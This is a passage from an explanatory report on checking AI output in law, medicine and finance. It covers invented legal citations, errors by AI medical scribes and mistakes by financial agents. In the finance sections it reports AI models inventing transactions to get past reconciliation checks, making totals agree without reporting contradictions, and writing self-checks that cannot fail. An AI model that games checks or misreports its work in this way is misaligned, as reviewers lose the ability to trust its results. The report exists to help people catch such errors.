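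The High Court called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but upheld the decision to prosecute. Rose (2026) explains in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* that the judges concluded the legal principles in the record were not wrong, which shows that an invented case can appear alongside a correct statement of the law. The judges did not say where the citation came from, so the claim that AI was involved rests on the Guardian, which reported that it understood the source to be an AI answer in an internet search.

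If the boy's lawyers had not challenged the decision, probably nobody outside the CPS would have read the record. An office that checks citations only when a document goes to court would have missed it. The CPS had already had a warning in July, when it admitted that AI had invented cases in its submissions in an extradition appeal. LawFuel's *Prosecution Lawyers to Apologise for Robot-Written Legal Submissions* (2026) puts the number at two. Those errors were found before the hearing and did not affect the judgment, but an invented case that nobody catches can end up in a judgment that later lawyers rely on.

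### Duties and sanctions

Lawyers' duty to check their filings is older than AI. Under Delaware's Rule 11, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law supports its legal claims, and an invented case is not existing law. In the *Leiske* order, Will accepts that lawyers may use AI to prepare filings, but holds that they cannot delegate the duty to verify to a paralegal or a program. A law firm shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional.

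Not knowing that AI makes errors is now a weak excuse for a lawyer. The think tank AEI points to *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, in which a federal appeal court listed the news stories, training courses and judicial warnings that should have alerted any lawyer. Calling the errors typos doesn't help much either. According to the law firm Steptoe, another federal appeal court in June 2026 suspended two immigration lawyers whose briefs contained nonexistent cases and false quotations, which they had later called typos.

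Lawyers must also be honest about what went wrong. Brinsa describes a US federal prosecutor who filed false quotations and then told the court he had filed a draft by mistake, without mentioning that he had used AI. The Justice Department's misconduct office found that he had knowingly violated his duty of candour. Mealey's *Lawyer Suspended; Court 'Deeply Troubled' By Conduct In Wake Of AI Questions* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Alabama barred a lawyer from practising in the district after finding that he had destroyed evidence of his AI use.

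Penalties vary widely. The New York State Bar Association's *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era* lists the factors that usually decide them, including how many cases were invented, whether any quotations were false, how promptly the lawyer admitted the error, and whether more errors followed a warning. The lawyers in *Mata* at first stood by the cases they had cited, and they and their firm paid $5,000.

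In July 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama (2025) concluded that reprimands and modest fines were not working. The lawyers in the case were defending a state agency, and the judge doubted that small penalties mean much when the client keeps the lawyer on. She removed three of the lawyers from the case. Before she ruled, their firm had hired a second firm to look for more errors, and 28 of the second firm's lawyers had checked more than 2,400 citations, according to ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers*.

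Some later penalties have been harsher. In June 2026 a Mississippi judge found invented citations in both sides' briefs in a dispute over a lawyer's fees. Steptoe reports that she removed all four lawyers and barred two of them from the district's courts for two years. An appeal court elsewhere charged a lawyer $1,500 for each false citation and quotation. ABA Journal's *Appeals court imposes higher sanction on attorney to deter 'unacceptable' misuse* reports that his written explanation to that court cited a subsection that does not exist.

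It is hard to tell whether tougher sanctions work. The number of decisions appears to have fallen in 2026, but the models improved over the same period. Sanctions also poorly suit people without lawyers, who file most of the errors. Many do not know that a chatbot can invent a case, and Liu and colleagues note that commercial databases can charge up to $100 per search. Canada has a free database covering every jurisdiction, so one tribunal there fairly observed that checking whether a case exists takes only a simple search.

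## Checking AI output in healthcare

A lawyer can look up a published case, but the source of most medical notes is a private conversation. An AI scribe listens to that conversation and drafts the note, which the clinician then edits and signs. Anyone with a recording of the visit can check the note against it. Decision support tools suggest a diagnosis or treatment, and there may be nothing to check a suggested diagnosis against until test results arrive or the patient gets worse.

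### Errors per sentence and per clinic day

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) ran the largest sentence-by-sentence check of AI notes, reported in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They had GPT-4 write 450 notes from transcripts of mock GP consultations, testing 18 set-ups on 25 consultations each. Two doctors compared every sentence of each note with the transcript, then searched the transcript for relevant facts missing from the note. A senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

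Hallucinations appeared in 191 of the 12,999 sentences in the notes (1.47%), and 84 of those were major. The notes wrongly left out 1,712 of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts (3.45%), and 286 of those omissions were major. Hallucinations were more likely than omissions to be major (44% against 17%), but there were so many more omissions that they made up more than three-quarters of the major errors.

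A rate of 1.47% sounds small until one multiplies it by a day's work:

errors per day = patients × sentences per patient × error rate

The notes averaged about 29 sentences and the transcripts about 110. If 1.47% of note sentences are hallucinated and 3.45% of transcript sentences are omitted, a GP who sees 25 patients a day would get about 11 hallucinated sentences (25 × 29 × 1.47%) and about 95 omissions (25 × 110 × 3.45%) daily. Each set-up produced 25 notes, so its results cover one such day.

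| Errors in 25 notes | Average of all 18 set-ups | One of the best set-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated sentences | 11 | 3 |
| Major hallucinations | 5 | 2 |
| Omitted sentences | 95 | 54 |
| Major omissions | 16 | 0 |

The results in the second column are encouraging, but the researchers kept adjusting their instructions while testing on the same small set of consultations, so the set-up might do worse on new ones. Some of their changes made the notes worse. When they had GPT-4 extract a list of facts before writing the note, instead of writing it directly, major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25 and major omissions from 24 to 47. A vendor could make a change like this without its customers noticing anything different on the screen.

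The study used a 2023 version of GPT-4, and most of the researchers worked for a company that sells a scribe. It also doesn't cover mishearing, because the model started from a written transcript. In practice, the patient watchdog Healthwatch England found that scribes had mistranscribed drug names and diagnoses (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*).

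### Three commercial scribes in 2026

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, tested three commercial scribes, which they do not name, on 142 mock consultations and collected 565 notes in June and August 2026. AI models compared the notes with the transcripts and proposed 13,678 possible errors. After a filter removed the less important ones, two models tried to refute each of the remaining 5,898, and a third broke ties. This left 618 findings in 177 of the 565 notes (31.3%).

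In blind checks of small samples, a physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21 findings, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12. Both also accepted every finding they saw that the AI review had rejected, 13 in all. The AI review may have been too strict, or the clinicians may have tended to agree with any finding they saw.

The largest group of findings (111) concerned allergies and medication, and the next largest concerned invented identities. In one recording the patient's name was inaudible, and the scribe called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. The scribes had no access to patient records, which would normally supply a name and sex. Two of the products recorded physical examinations that could not have happened, because the consultations were by telephone. 24.8% of notes contained an error even when invented identities and dates were not counted.

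One kind of error did not fit any published category. A clinician proposed a thumb splint, then immediately chose a wrist brace instead, but the note read "Thumb spica applied". Because the clinician had mentioned the splint, a quick search of the transcript would have appeared to confirm the note.

The figure of one note in three depends heavily on how strictly the reviewer judges. The researchers reviewed 115 of the notes again using different standards:

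| Reviewer and instruction | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|
| Original models, told to reject any finding they could defensibly refute | 28% |
| The more lenient of the two models alone, same instruction | 55% |
| The stricter model alone, told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected | 97% |

None of these figures is the true rate, so a clinic choosing between two scribes should ignore the vendors' percentages unless both used the same method. It is better off running both products on the same consultations. The comparison would need many consultations, because the 95% confidence interval for the 28% figure is 20.5% to 36.6%, and a test of that size could not reliably distinguish products whose rates differ by ten points.

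Differences in method probably also explain much of the variation in hallucination rates across the wider research. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites published rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. It also describes a review of 30 such studies, only one of which analysed the risk to patients.

Fox and his co-authors sell evaluation tools, so they benefit if buyers think scribes need more evaluation. But they have published their prompts and all 618 findings, which lets others check their judgements.

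### Why omissions are harder to find

A checker can look for invented statements by going through a note's 29 or so sentences and asking whether anyone said each one. The note doesn't show where something is missing, so to look for omissions the checker has to read about 110 sentences of conversation, most of which were rightly left out, and decide which of the rest matter.

AI checkers are particularly bad at noticing missing information. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of notes that were identical except for one planted error to test whether eight designs of AI checker rated the flawed note lower. A checker that guesses would score 0.5. The designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing.

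Rewording the instructions did not fix the problem. Having the checker list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note helped somewhat. One version caught 25% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 3% of the complete ones, and another caught 37% and wrongly flagged 6%. Both versions missed omissions when the fact appeared elsewhere in the note, such as when an examination finding was missing from the examination section but mentioned in passing under the diagnosis.

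Clinicians may not share the tendency to miss omissions more often than factual mistakes. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment with planted errors in which physicians caught both about equally often. The clinician who saw the patient also has an advantage over a lawyer checking a deposition summary, because she may remember what the note left out, although she will remember less by the end of a clinic with 25 patients.

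TechTarget describes a study of AI-drafted discharge summaries, which record what happened in hospital for the patient's next doctor. The researchers considered the summaries' high omission rate the biggest obstacle to using them. Physicians reported less burnout even though the drafts did not save them time.

### Errors in clinicians' own notes

A scribe could make all these mistakes and still be an improvement on tired people typing from memory. Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier study that found an average of one error and four omissions per human-written note. The set-up in the second column of the table above did better, with about 0.1 hallucinations and 2.2 omissions per note. But different reviewers counted the errors in the two studies, and that alone can easily produce a gap of this size.

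Comparisons that review AI and human notes in the same way are more reliable, and they have favoured the human notes. Fox and colleagues describe one in which 30 raters scored notes from 11 AI scribes and 18 human note-takers on five standard cases, without knowing which were which. The AI notes scored lower on every aspect of quality. In a vendor's study of its own product, reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes for the same visits.

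Human notes are a poor standard of completeness. In the AI-checker study, models compared 98 clinician-written notes with their transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The average was about 11 per note in one collection and 7 in the other. In the first collection, more than half were missing facts. Many clinicians presumably left things out on purpose, so these figures partly reflect how demanding the models were. Even so, an old note is not a safe reference for testing an AI scribe, and the recording is a better one.

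### Reviewing a note before signing it

The best time to review an AI-drafted note is straight after the visit, while the clinician remembers the conversation and before anyone acts on the draft. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells organisations to make sure users review and approve any output before further action. A referral letter or prescription based on the draft would count as further action.

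Before opening the draft note, the clinician can take a few seconds to recall what it has to contain, such as the main complaint, her diagnosis, any change in treatment and the symptoms that should bring the patient back. She can then check the note for each one. The same approach helped the AI checkers, and the clinician has a better idea of which facts matter, but the benchmark did not test it on clinicians.

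She can then check the details most likely to cause harm. The left–right example in this table is invented, and the others come from *One note in three*.

| Check | What can go wrong | Compare with |
|---|---|---|
| Drug names | Ibuprofen becomes nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug | Medication list and prescription |
| Doses | Up to two paracetamol tablets four times a day becomes one | Prescription, or the recording |
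| Allergies | An inaudible answer becomes an aspirin allergy | Patient record, or ask the patient again |
| Negations | Red, swollen knees become knees with no redness or swelling | Examination findings |
| Left and right | Pain in the left hip becomes pain in the right hip | Examination findings and the scan request |
| Examination | A phone call produces findings from a physical examination | What the clinician actually did |
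| Tests and treatment | An ECG that still needs booking becomes one already done | Orders in the record system |
| Diagnosis | The clinician tells the patient it is gastroenteritis, and the note has no diagnosis | What the clinician told the patient |

The aspirin allergy appeared in a consultation about chest pain. Aspirin is an early treatment for a suspected heart attack, so a doctor relying on the note might have withheld it. Drugs, doses and allergies are worth checking first because errors in them can harm a patient the same day.

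Negations are easy to misread because "no fever" and "fever" look much alike in a list of symptoms. Negation errors made up about 30% of the hallucinations that Asgari and colleagues found. The 2026 audit's searches for specific kinds of error found only four mix-ups of left and right, but checking for one takes a few seconds, and missing it could lead a surgeon to operate on the wrong side of the body.

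The plan also needs careful reading, because colleagues and patients act on it. It is especially risky for the note to record a test or treatment that was never done. If it lists an ECG that never happened, the next doctor may see no reason to order one.

If the clinician can't remember whether the patient said something, she should check the transcript. The transcript may itself have a drug name wrong, so the audio is the better source if the system keeps it. If neither settles the question, she can call the patient or mark the point as unconfirmed. A plausible guess is worse than a gap, because a later reader will think the patient said it.

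Clinicians can also prevent some errors during the visit. Saying "your right knee is swollen" or "so you have no allergies to any medicines" gives an AI scribe an unambiguous sentence and the patient a chance to object. NHS England suggests training staff in how to speak for the scribe and where to put the microphone. It also warns that accuracy may vary with accents, regional dialects and speech impairments, and for people who speak English as a second language. Clinicians may need to review notes for these patients more slowly.

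If a proper check takes two minutes, checking 25 notes takes 50 minutes, which could use up whatever time an AI scribe saved. In a randomised trial comparing two scribes with ordinary note-taking in outpatient clinics, some measures of burnout improved, but both products continued to make clinically significant errors (Cheng, 2026, *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time*). If a clinic fills the saved time with extra appointments, its staff lose the time they need to find those errors.

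Clinicians will miss some errors when they review notes, and a clinic won't know how many unless someone audits the signed notes. Each month, a colleague who was not at the visits could compare a random sample with the recordings, looking for anything the notes left out or made up. Comparing the scribe's first drafts with the signed versions would also show how many errors the clinicians had caught. If the drafts contain errors and the signed notes are almost identical to them, clinicians are approving notes without reading them properly.

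### Planted mistakes and invented advice

Decision support is also vulnerable to errors introduced by the person asking. A doctor might mistype a test result or copy in an allergy that a scribe invented. Researchers simulate this by planting a false detail in a written case and seeing how the model responds.

Respan, a software vendor, summarises two studies of this kind. In the first, models repeated or elaborated on the false detail in up to 83% of cases. A one-line instruction meant to prevent this lowered the rate only to 44.2%. In the second, from 2026, the rate was 65% for GPT-5 and 53% for the older GPT-4o.

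Every question in the tests contained a falsehood, so these rates roughly measure how often a tool misses its user's mistake, not how often it gives a wrong answer in ordinary use. Both models are now out of date, and current ones may behave differently. Until someone shows that they do, it is safer to check the facts in a question before sending it.

Tools also introduce errors of their own. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* tested AI treatment recommendations for patients whose stroke was caused by a blocked blood vessel. A single model had an average hallucination rate of 33.6% and an average omission rate of 38.5%. Dividing the work among several cooperating agents lowered these rates to 20.6% and 24.5%, which still leaves many errors for an emergency doctor to catch. In one failure, the model identified the relevant details about the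 patient but reached the wrong conclusion because of something it had invented, so a doctor who checked only the patient's details would have missed the error.

Popularity is a poor guide to choosing a medical AI tool. In *Do No Harm?*, Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood (2026) tested 1,500 custom versions of ChatGPT offered for medical use. Between 25% and 30% scored low on factual accuracy, and accuracy had almost no relationship with the number of conversations or reviews. The study relied on automated scoring and repeated a single exam-style case, so the results are weak evidence about any particular tool.

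*Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) benchmarked 18 models and found that specialist medical models did best at diagnosis, while general models did best at decision support and dialogue. A hospital that wants help with treatment choices should therefore test tools on that task rather than rely on a specialist label.

Decision support can also prevent many errors. In the rheumatology trial described earlier, students with a model got the first diagnosis right in 45 more cases per 100 than students without one, although experienced specialists would have had less to gain.

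AI can also help check documents against a patient's record. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which the best AI checker agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in AI-written summaries of hospital stays. A checker like this could be a useful second check on what a document contains, but it would not make up for the weakness on omissions.

Most of this evidence comes from written cases, where someone has already chosen the relevant facts. The physicians in the earlier trials with planted errors also worked from such cases. In a clinic, the doctor has to notice the relevant facts herself, and a plausible suggestion might stop her from looking for more.

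### When to form a diagnosis first

A doctor who reads an AI tool's suggestion first may never find out what she would have concluded without it. Forming her own view first is most worthwhile when the diagnosis is open, when a mistake could do serious harm, or when the case has an unusual feature that the tool might overlook. It matters less for a factual question, such as the maximum dose of a common drug, which she can check in a trusted reference.

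For example, a doctor might see a patient who has had a headache for three days. Before consulting an AI tool, she writes down the most likely cause, the dangerous causes she wants to rule out, and the findings that would change her mind. She then gives the tool the patient's symptoms and findings but not her diagnosis, because a model that tends to accept what it is told may simply agree with her.

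If the tool suggests something else, she can ask which finding supports it and check that finding in the record or by examining the patient again. If it suggests a dangerous cause that was not on her list, a quick test may be worth doing even if she thinks the tool is probably wrong. Agreement also deserves some caution, because the tool has only what she typed and can't detect a stiff neck that she missed.

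A doctor who writes down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's suggestion may still be swayed by it, as the reversals in the missile simulation suggest. With a written list of reasons, the doctor can at least check the suggestion against them. The evidence for this procedure comes from experiments on how people defer to machines, not from a measured fall in misdiagnoses.

### Rules and responsibility in late 2026

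In Great Britain, the main legal question is whether a product is a medical device, which would bring it under safety regulations. The regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), published *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* in July 2026. Under this document, a scribe is not a medical device if it only transcribes or summarises a visit for a clinician to review. A product that suggests diagnoses or treatments, or orders follow-up tests by itself, is a medical device.

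Whether an AI scribe counts as a medical device depends on the manufacturer's claims as well as what the software does. A scribe can count as one because its manufacturer advertises that it "guides diagnosis", even if an identical product sold without that claim does not. A disclaimer does not exempt a scribe that suggests diagnoses through an "insights" button. A new feature can also turn an unregulated scribe into a medical device, so a clinic should ask about the product's regulatory status after major updates.

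Stanciuc reported in August that 27 scribes were in use and that none came under medical device regulation. The Royal College of Physicians is concerned about the MHRA's position and points out that scribes not only transcribe but also interpret what people say and decide what is important. Earlier NHS guidance had required suppliers to register their products as Class I medical devices before joining the NHS's supplier list. According to BMJ Group's *AI scribes*, critics also object that the MHRA's position relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have not been trained to assess.

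The objection has some force. The exemption for summaries assumes that a clinician will review them, but the audits counted errors in drafts and did not measure how many a busy clinician catches. At an MHRA workshop that Fox and colleagues describe, participants worried that clinicians check less as a product proves reliable. But clinicians would still need to review summaries under device regulation, because a scribe that passed its assessment could transcribe a drug name incorrectly.

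NHS England tells health services to appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a log of hazards, train staff and audit notes continually, whether or not a scribe is a medical device. They should also collect and analyse their own monitoring data separately from the manufacturer's. Suppliers certify themselves for the NHS list, and NHS England checks only that they have completed the requirements, so being on the list is not evidence that a scribe is accurate.

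Australia's regulator makes a similar distinction. It exempts scribes that only transcribe conversations, but treats a scribe as a medical device if it produces a diagnosis or recommendation that the clinician did not state. The United States has yet to make such a distinction. Its Food and Drug Administration published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices in August 2026 and invited comments until 19 October. A month earlier, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, had reported that few independent studies had examined the accuracy of AI note-taking tools.

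In England, the clinician remains responsible for reviewing and correcting a note, no matter who or what drafted it. The NHS organisation may also be liable if an error harms a patient, particularly where it owes the patient a duty of care it cannot delegate. NHS England advises organisations to limit their financial exposure through contracts that set out the supplier's responsibilities and liability. Those contracts should also specify how long the supplier keeps the audio, the transcript and the first draft. Without these records, it may be impossible to establish after an injury whether the patient misspoke, the AI scribe made a mistake, or the clinician changed a correct note.

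## Checking AI output in finance

Most figures in a financial document come from a record that someone can open, such as a company's accounts, a ledger or a bank statement. A reviewer in finance is therefore better placed to catch errors than a clinician who checks a note from memory. Accountants also already have checks they developed to catch human slips and fraud. But a wrong figure looks just like a right one, and accounts can balance even when they contain errors.

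### Plausible numbers

Suppose an analyst asks a model for a note on a food company whose sales rose from £44.0 million in 2024 to £48.2 million in 2025. The note could contain several kinds of error.

| Error | What the note says | What the accounts say |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong period | Sales in 2025 were £44.0m | That was the 2024 figure |
| Wrong unit | The company owes its bank £6,150 | The table is in thousands, so it owes £6.15m |
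| Wrong calculation | Sales rose from £44.0m to £48.2m, or 8.7% | The rise was 9.5% (the model divided by the later figure) |
| Invented reference | Note 31 gives a pension deficit of £2.3m | There are only 27 notes |
| Explanation of a wrong number | Sales were flat because shoppers bought fewer frozen meals | Sales grew |

Searching a company's accounts for a wrong figure may not expose the error, whereas looking up an invented legal case turns up nothing or a different case. An analyst who searches the accounts for £44.0 million can find it on the right line of the right page, one column away from the figure she needs. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "right number, wrong account" error. Its test of financial agents checks separately whether a figure's value is right and whether it belongs to the company, item, period and unit that the agent attached to it.

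A number also has fewer details that could look wrong than a legal case does. An experienced lawyer may notice an odd case name, court or subject, but sales of £44.0 million look odd only to someone who already knows roughly what they should be. That person would probably question a bank debt of £6,150, but might miss a figure from the previous year, which is usually about the right size. The explanation about frozen meals makes the error even harder to notice, because a reader who has been given a reason for flat sales has less reason to check the sales figure.

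### Where financial agents go wrong

*FinRetrieval* (2026), a test of agents that look up financial data, traced the causes of all 46 errors made by its best set-up, a Claude Opus model with reasoning switched on. In 29 of them, the agent interpreted the question correctly but used the wrong period because the database labelled quarters and years by undocumented conventions. In another nine, it picked a similar series, such as gross production instead of net production.

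*FinVerify* (2026) sorted 190 agent errors and found a very different mix. Missing, wrong or unsupported evidence accounted for 76%, and a wrong definition, method or formula for 17%. Only three were classed as wrong-period errors. The two sets of agents had different tasks and tools, and *FinVerify* put each error in a single category, so it might have counted a figure from the wrong year as wrong evidence. A firm can't assume that its own tool will make the same mistakes as either set of agents.

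Arithmetic caused few errors in either study. Herambourg, Siuda and Smietanska (2025) had earlier tested five chatbots on 500 everyday calculation problems. The chatbots got 45–63% right, and a third of their errors were miscalculations. Agents can now use a program to do arithmetic, which may explain the difference. Redoing the arithmetic is still worthwhile, but it will miss most of these agents' errors.

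Building a financial model from scratch is harder than looking up a figure. *MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 agents on 101 spreadsheet tasks, the longest of which would take an experienced person about 33 hours. The most accurate agent got every answer right 59% of the time on tasks of at least medium difficulty, and 45% of the time on the hardest tasks. The best overall pass rate was 16%, but that standard also covers layout and ease of reuse. The study has no human baseline.

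Misread instructions caused 44% of the inaccurate workbooks, and poor professional judgement caused 28%. Among the Claude and GPT agents, these two causes accounted for 85% of the inaccurate workbooks. In one question, agents had to find how much cash had come in from shareholders. The correct answer was 26.4 million, but seven agents gave the total balance of share capital, 933.6 million. Someone who checked that balance would have found it in the workbook and might have approved the answer.

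Correct early figures in an AI's calculation are weak evidence that the later ones are correct. In *RiskReason* (2026), a test of financial risk decisions, models sometimes calculated the opening figures correctly but then failed to carry the updated balances into later steps.

The top AI score on a test of financial analyst work by the evaluation company Vals AI has risen. OpenAI's o3 led the first version with 48.3%, according to The Decoder. By June 2026 the best score on version 1.1 was 64.4%, according to Vals AI's *Finance Agent*. The questions may have changed between versions, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

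### Financial training that led to more invented figures

*When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (Li and Liu, 2026) tested whether training a model on financial text makes it more accurate with figures. Li and Liu trained one version of Mistral-7B, a small open model, on about 1,000 samples of financial writing, and another on the same samples plus 2,500 financial questions and calculation exercises. The original and both trained versions then summarised 240 financial passages.

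The researchers divided invented quantities into three levels by how hard they are to detect. Simple software can find an amount with a currency, such as "USD 1.3 billion". To check an amount without one, such as "3.3 billion", the software has to pick out the number and look for it in the source. A phrase such as "maintained stable debt levels" contains no number, so the checker has to understand what the phrase means.

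| Share of summaries flagged | Original model | Trained on financial writing | Also trained on questions and calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount with a currency | 5.4% | 82.5% | 90.8% |
| Amount without a currency | 3.3% | 34.6% | 45.8% |
| Claim that implies a quantity | 17.9% | 3.8% | 13.3% |

(The abstract gives 98% where the results give 90.8%.)

One passage reported that a company's data centre revenue had risen 142% and gave no amounts. The original model repeated the 142%. Both trained versions wrote that the company had revenue of USD 1.3 billion, and one put its growth at 13%, the other at 11%. They had apparently learned what a financial summary usually contains and supplied figures the passage didn't give. The phrase "operating cash flow of USD" appeared in 97% of one version's summaries and 80% of the other's.

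Neither poor arithmetic nor the amount of training explains the problem. A version trained only on calculations got within 1% of the right answer on 32% of test problems, while the original model never did. When Li and Liu trained a version on 3,500 samples of financial writing alone, it produced fewer flagged amounts than the version trained on 1,000, though this was partly because it got stuck repeating sentences.

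In Li and Liu's tests, the strict measure, which looks only for amounts with a currency, flagged far more of the trained models' summaries than the other two measures did. This gives little support to their warning that strict measures understate the risk. The strict measure also flagged some correct figures. On real company filings that contained amounts, it flagged 35% of the original model's summaries, which the researchers attribute to amounts the model had copied faithfully. Most of the 17.9% in the table were also false alarms.

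The passages that contained no amounts give a cleaner comparison, because any amount in the summary must be invented. The original model added an amount to 0.8% of its summaries, while the two trained versions did so in 96.7% and 90.0%. This was one small, old model trained on a few thousand samples, so large commercial finance models may behave quite differently. But a buyer can easily run the same test by removing key figures from some documents and checking whether the tool makes up replacements.

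### Closing the books month after month

At the end of each month, accountants check that they have recorded every transaction, compare the balances with outside records, and finalize the figures that the next month starts from. In 2025 Penrose, which sells accounting software, tested whether AI models could do this for a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue. It used a year of the company's records and compared the models' results with those of a certified public accountant.

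In an experiment reported in Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025), the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's after the first month. Errors then compounded until overall balances were more than 15% out, or about half a million dollars. Models put some transactions in the wrong category and recorded others before correctly interpreting the source data. They then struggled to correct these mistakes and eventually stopped trying.

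Penrose's test included checks that compared the books with outside records. Penrose reported that models could get past these checks by inventing transactions or pulling in unrelated ones to make up the difference. A manager who saw only that the month's books had reconciled would have had no reason to look further.

The test covered one company and models that are now well out of date. Penrose also benefits if businesses conclude that a general chatbot can't do their accounts. People who use AI for part of the job have had better results. Public Accountant describes a Stanford–MIT study in which accountants using AI bookkeeping tools closed their monthly books 7.5 days sooner on average, without a drop in quality.

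Newer tests also find that models are unreliable at month-end work, though these tests do not follow one company through a year. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 tasks set at ten invented companies. The researchers work for Mercor, which built the test with Ramp, a finance software company. Claude Fable 5 did best, meeting 56.4% of the marking criteria. Each model tried every task eight times, and none got more than 2.6% of the tasks completely right on all eight tries. For 93 of the tasks, no model got everything right on any try. The researchers selected the tasks partly because three earlier models did badly on them, so scores on routine bookkeeping should be higher.

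DualEntry, another seller of accounting software, tested 19 general models on 101 accounting workflows. The best was 77.3% accurate, according to Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting*. In a later round, no model scored above 85%, according to DualEntry's *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting* (2026).

*FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tried to fix the problem by showing models where their accounts disagree. It gave six models sets of invoices, bank statements and other documents, and asked for ledger entries and a balance sheet. The best model got 46% of the balance sheets exactly right. Some models' balance sheets did not match their own entries. DeepSeek Chat's entries added up to the correct balance sheet in 47% of cases, but it reported the correct one in only 7%.

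When the researchers showed three of the models these mismatches and let them revise, the share of correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points. But some sets contained documents that contradicted each other, and the right response was to report the contradiction. After the same feedback, the share of these sets that the models correctly identified fell by 13, 17 and 52 points (the smallest fall could be due to chance). A model told to make the totals agree may do so without reporting a problem that a person needs to see.

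### Five existing checks

| Check | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Trace each figure to its source | Wrong company, period or unit; invented references | Wrong calculations; missing items |
| Recalculate from the source figures | Wrong sums, signs and growth rates | A correct sum of the wrong figures |
| Compare control totals | Missing or duplicated records | Errors that cancel out; entries in the wrong account |
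| Reconcile to an outside statement | Invented transactions; unrecorded payments | Entries in the wrong account; anything the statement does not cover |
| Have a second person review the work | Misread instructions; poor judgement | Anything the reviewer accepts from the preparer without checking |

**Tracing** means opening the filing or invoice and reading the column heading, the units and any footnote as well as the number. Checkers should find the document themselves where possible, because the model may cite the wrong one even when its figure is right. In part of the *FinBalance* test, 52% of the entries with the correct account and amount cited the wrong documents. Stronger instructions about citations made almost no difference.

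**Recalculation** should start from the source figures. A checker who reuses the model's formula will reproduce its mistake. In the food company example, dividing £4.2 million by £48.2 million a second time still gives 8.7%.

**Control totals** are counts and sums that should be the same before and after a piece of work. If 412 invoices worth £96,300 go into a system, the same number and value should come out. *Is AI being asked to solve the wrong problem*, from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, lists others, such as an opening balance plus the period's movements equalling the closing balance. It also notes that a model with 99.9% accuracy would still get ten records wrong in a ledger of 10,000. Ordinary software can calculate control totals over every record at almost no cost, so there is little reason to use a language model for them.

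**Reconciliation** compares the books with a record that someone else keeps, such as a bank statement. It is the best protection against transactions that never happened. In the accounting problems from *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* (2026), agents' records omitted some transactions and duplicated others. One record included a payment for a sandwich that nobody had mentioned, and a bank statement would show no matching payment.

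Separating the preparer from the reviewer matters more with AI because an agent often writes the checks on its own work. Poeltl and colleagues describe an agent that set a forecast at the average of the past five years, then checked that it lay between the lowest and highest values from those years. This check could not fail, because an average always lies within that range. In dozens of other workbooks, the overall status could read "OK" even when some of the checks behind it were broken.

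Errors are easier to notice if the reviewer reads the original request before the workbook and writes down roughly what the answer should be. A reviewer with a rough estimate would have noticed when one agent let the share of customers using a product grow past 100%, which made the market look about 50 times too large. A second model can help with the review, but it may misread the request in the same way as the first.

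*AuditBench*, a test of models on auditing tasks, notes that human auditors also frequently miss errors despite extensive procedures. The checks work best together, because an entry that passes one can still fail another.

### A total that agrees with two wrong entries

Suppose a café uses an agent to record its payments for March.

| Payment | Bank statement | Ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Alder Supplies | £1,450 | £1,540 |
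| Birch Repairs | £2,360 | £2,270 |
| Rent | £3,000 | £3,000 |
| Wages | £8,400 | £8,400 |
| **Total** | **£15,210** | **£15,210** |

The agent recorded £90 too much for Alder and £90 too little for Birch. Each column has four payments, the totals match, and the café's closing bank balance is correct. But the ledger wrongly shows that Alder owes the café a £90 refund and that the café still owes Birch £90, so the café might pay Birch twice.

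Two errors in a ledger can cancel out, so that its total still agrees with the bank statement. Matching each payment to its own line on the bank statement would expose both errors, as would comparing the ledger with the suppliers' statements. Accidental errors rarely cancel out exactly, but an AI agent that adjusts entries until the totals agree can easily produce errors that do.

Even matching every payment would not reveal that one is in the wrong account. In one *APEX-Accounting* task, a law firm pays some costs on behalf of clients and records them in a special account. That account and a supporting ledger both had a balance of zero. Muse Spark 1.1 reported that the two agreed and that the main accounts needed no adjustment.

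The firm had recorded $23,500 of fees for contract lawyers as an ordinary expense, but they belonged in that account. The two totals agreed because both left out these fees. The model had found the bills but had not opened the document that set out how to treat them. To catch an error like this, a reviewer has to start from the bills and check where each one belongs.

### Regulators and the lack of public cases

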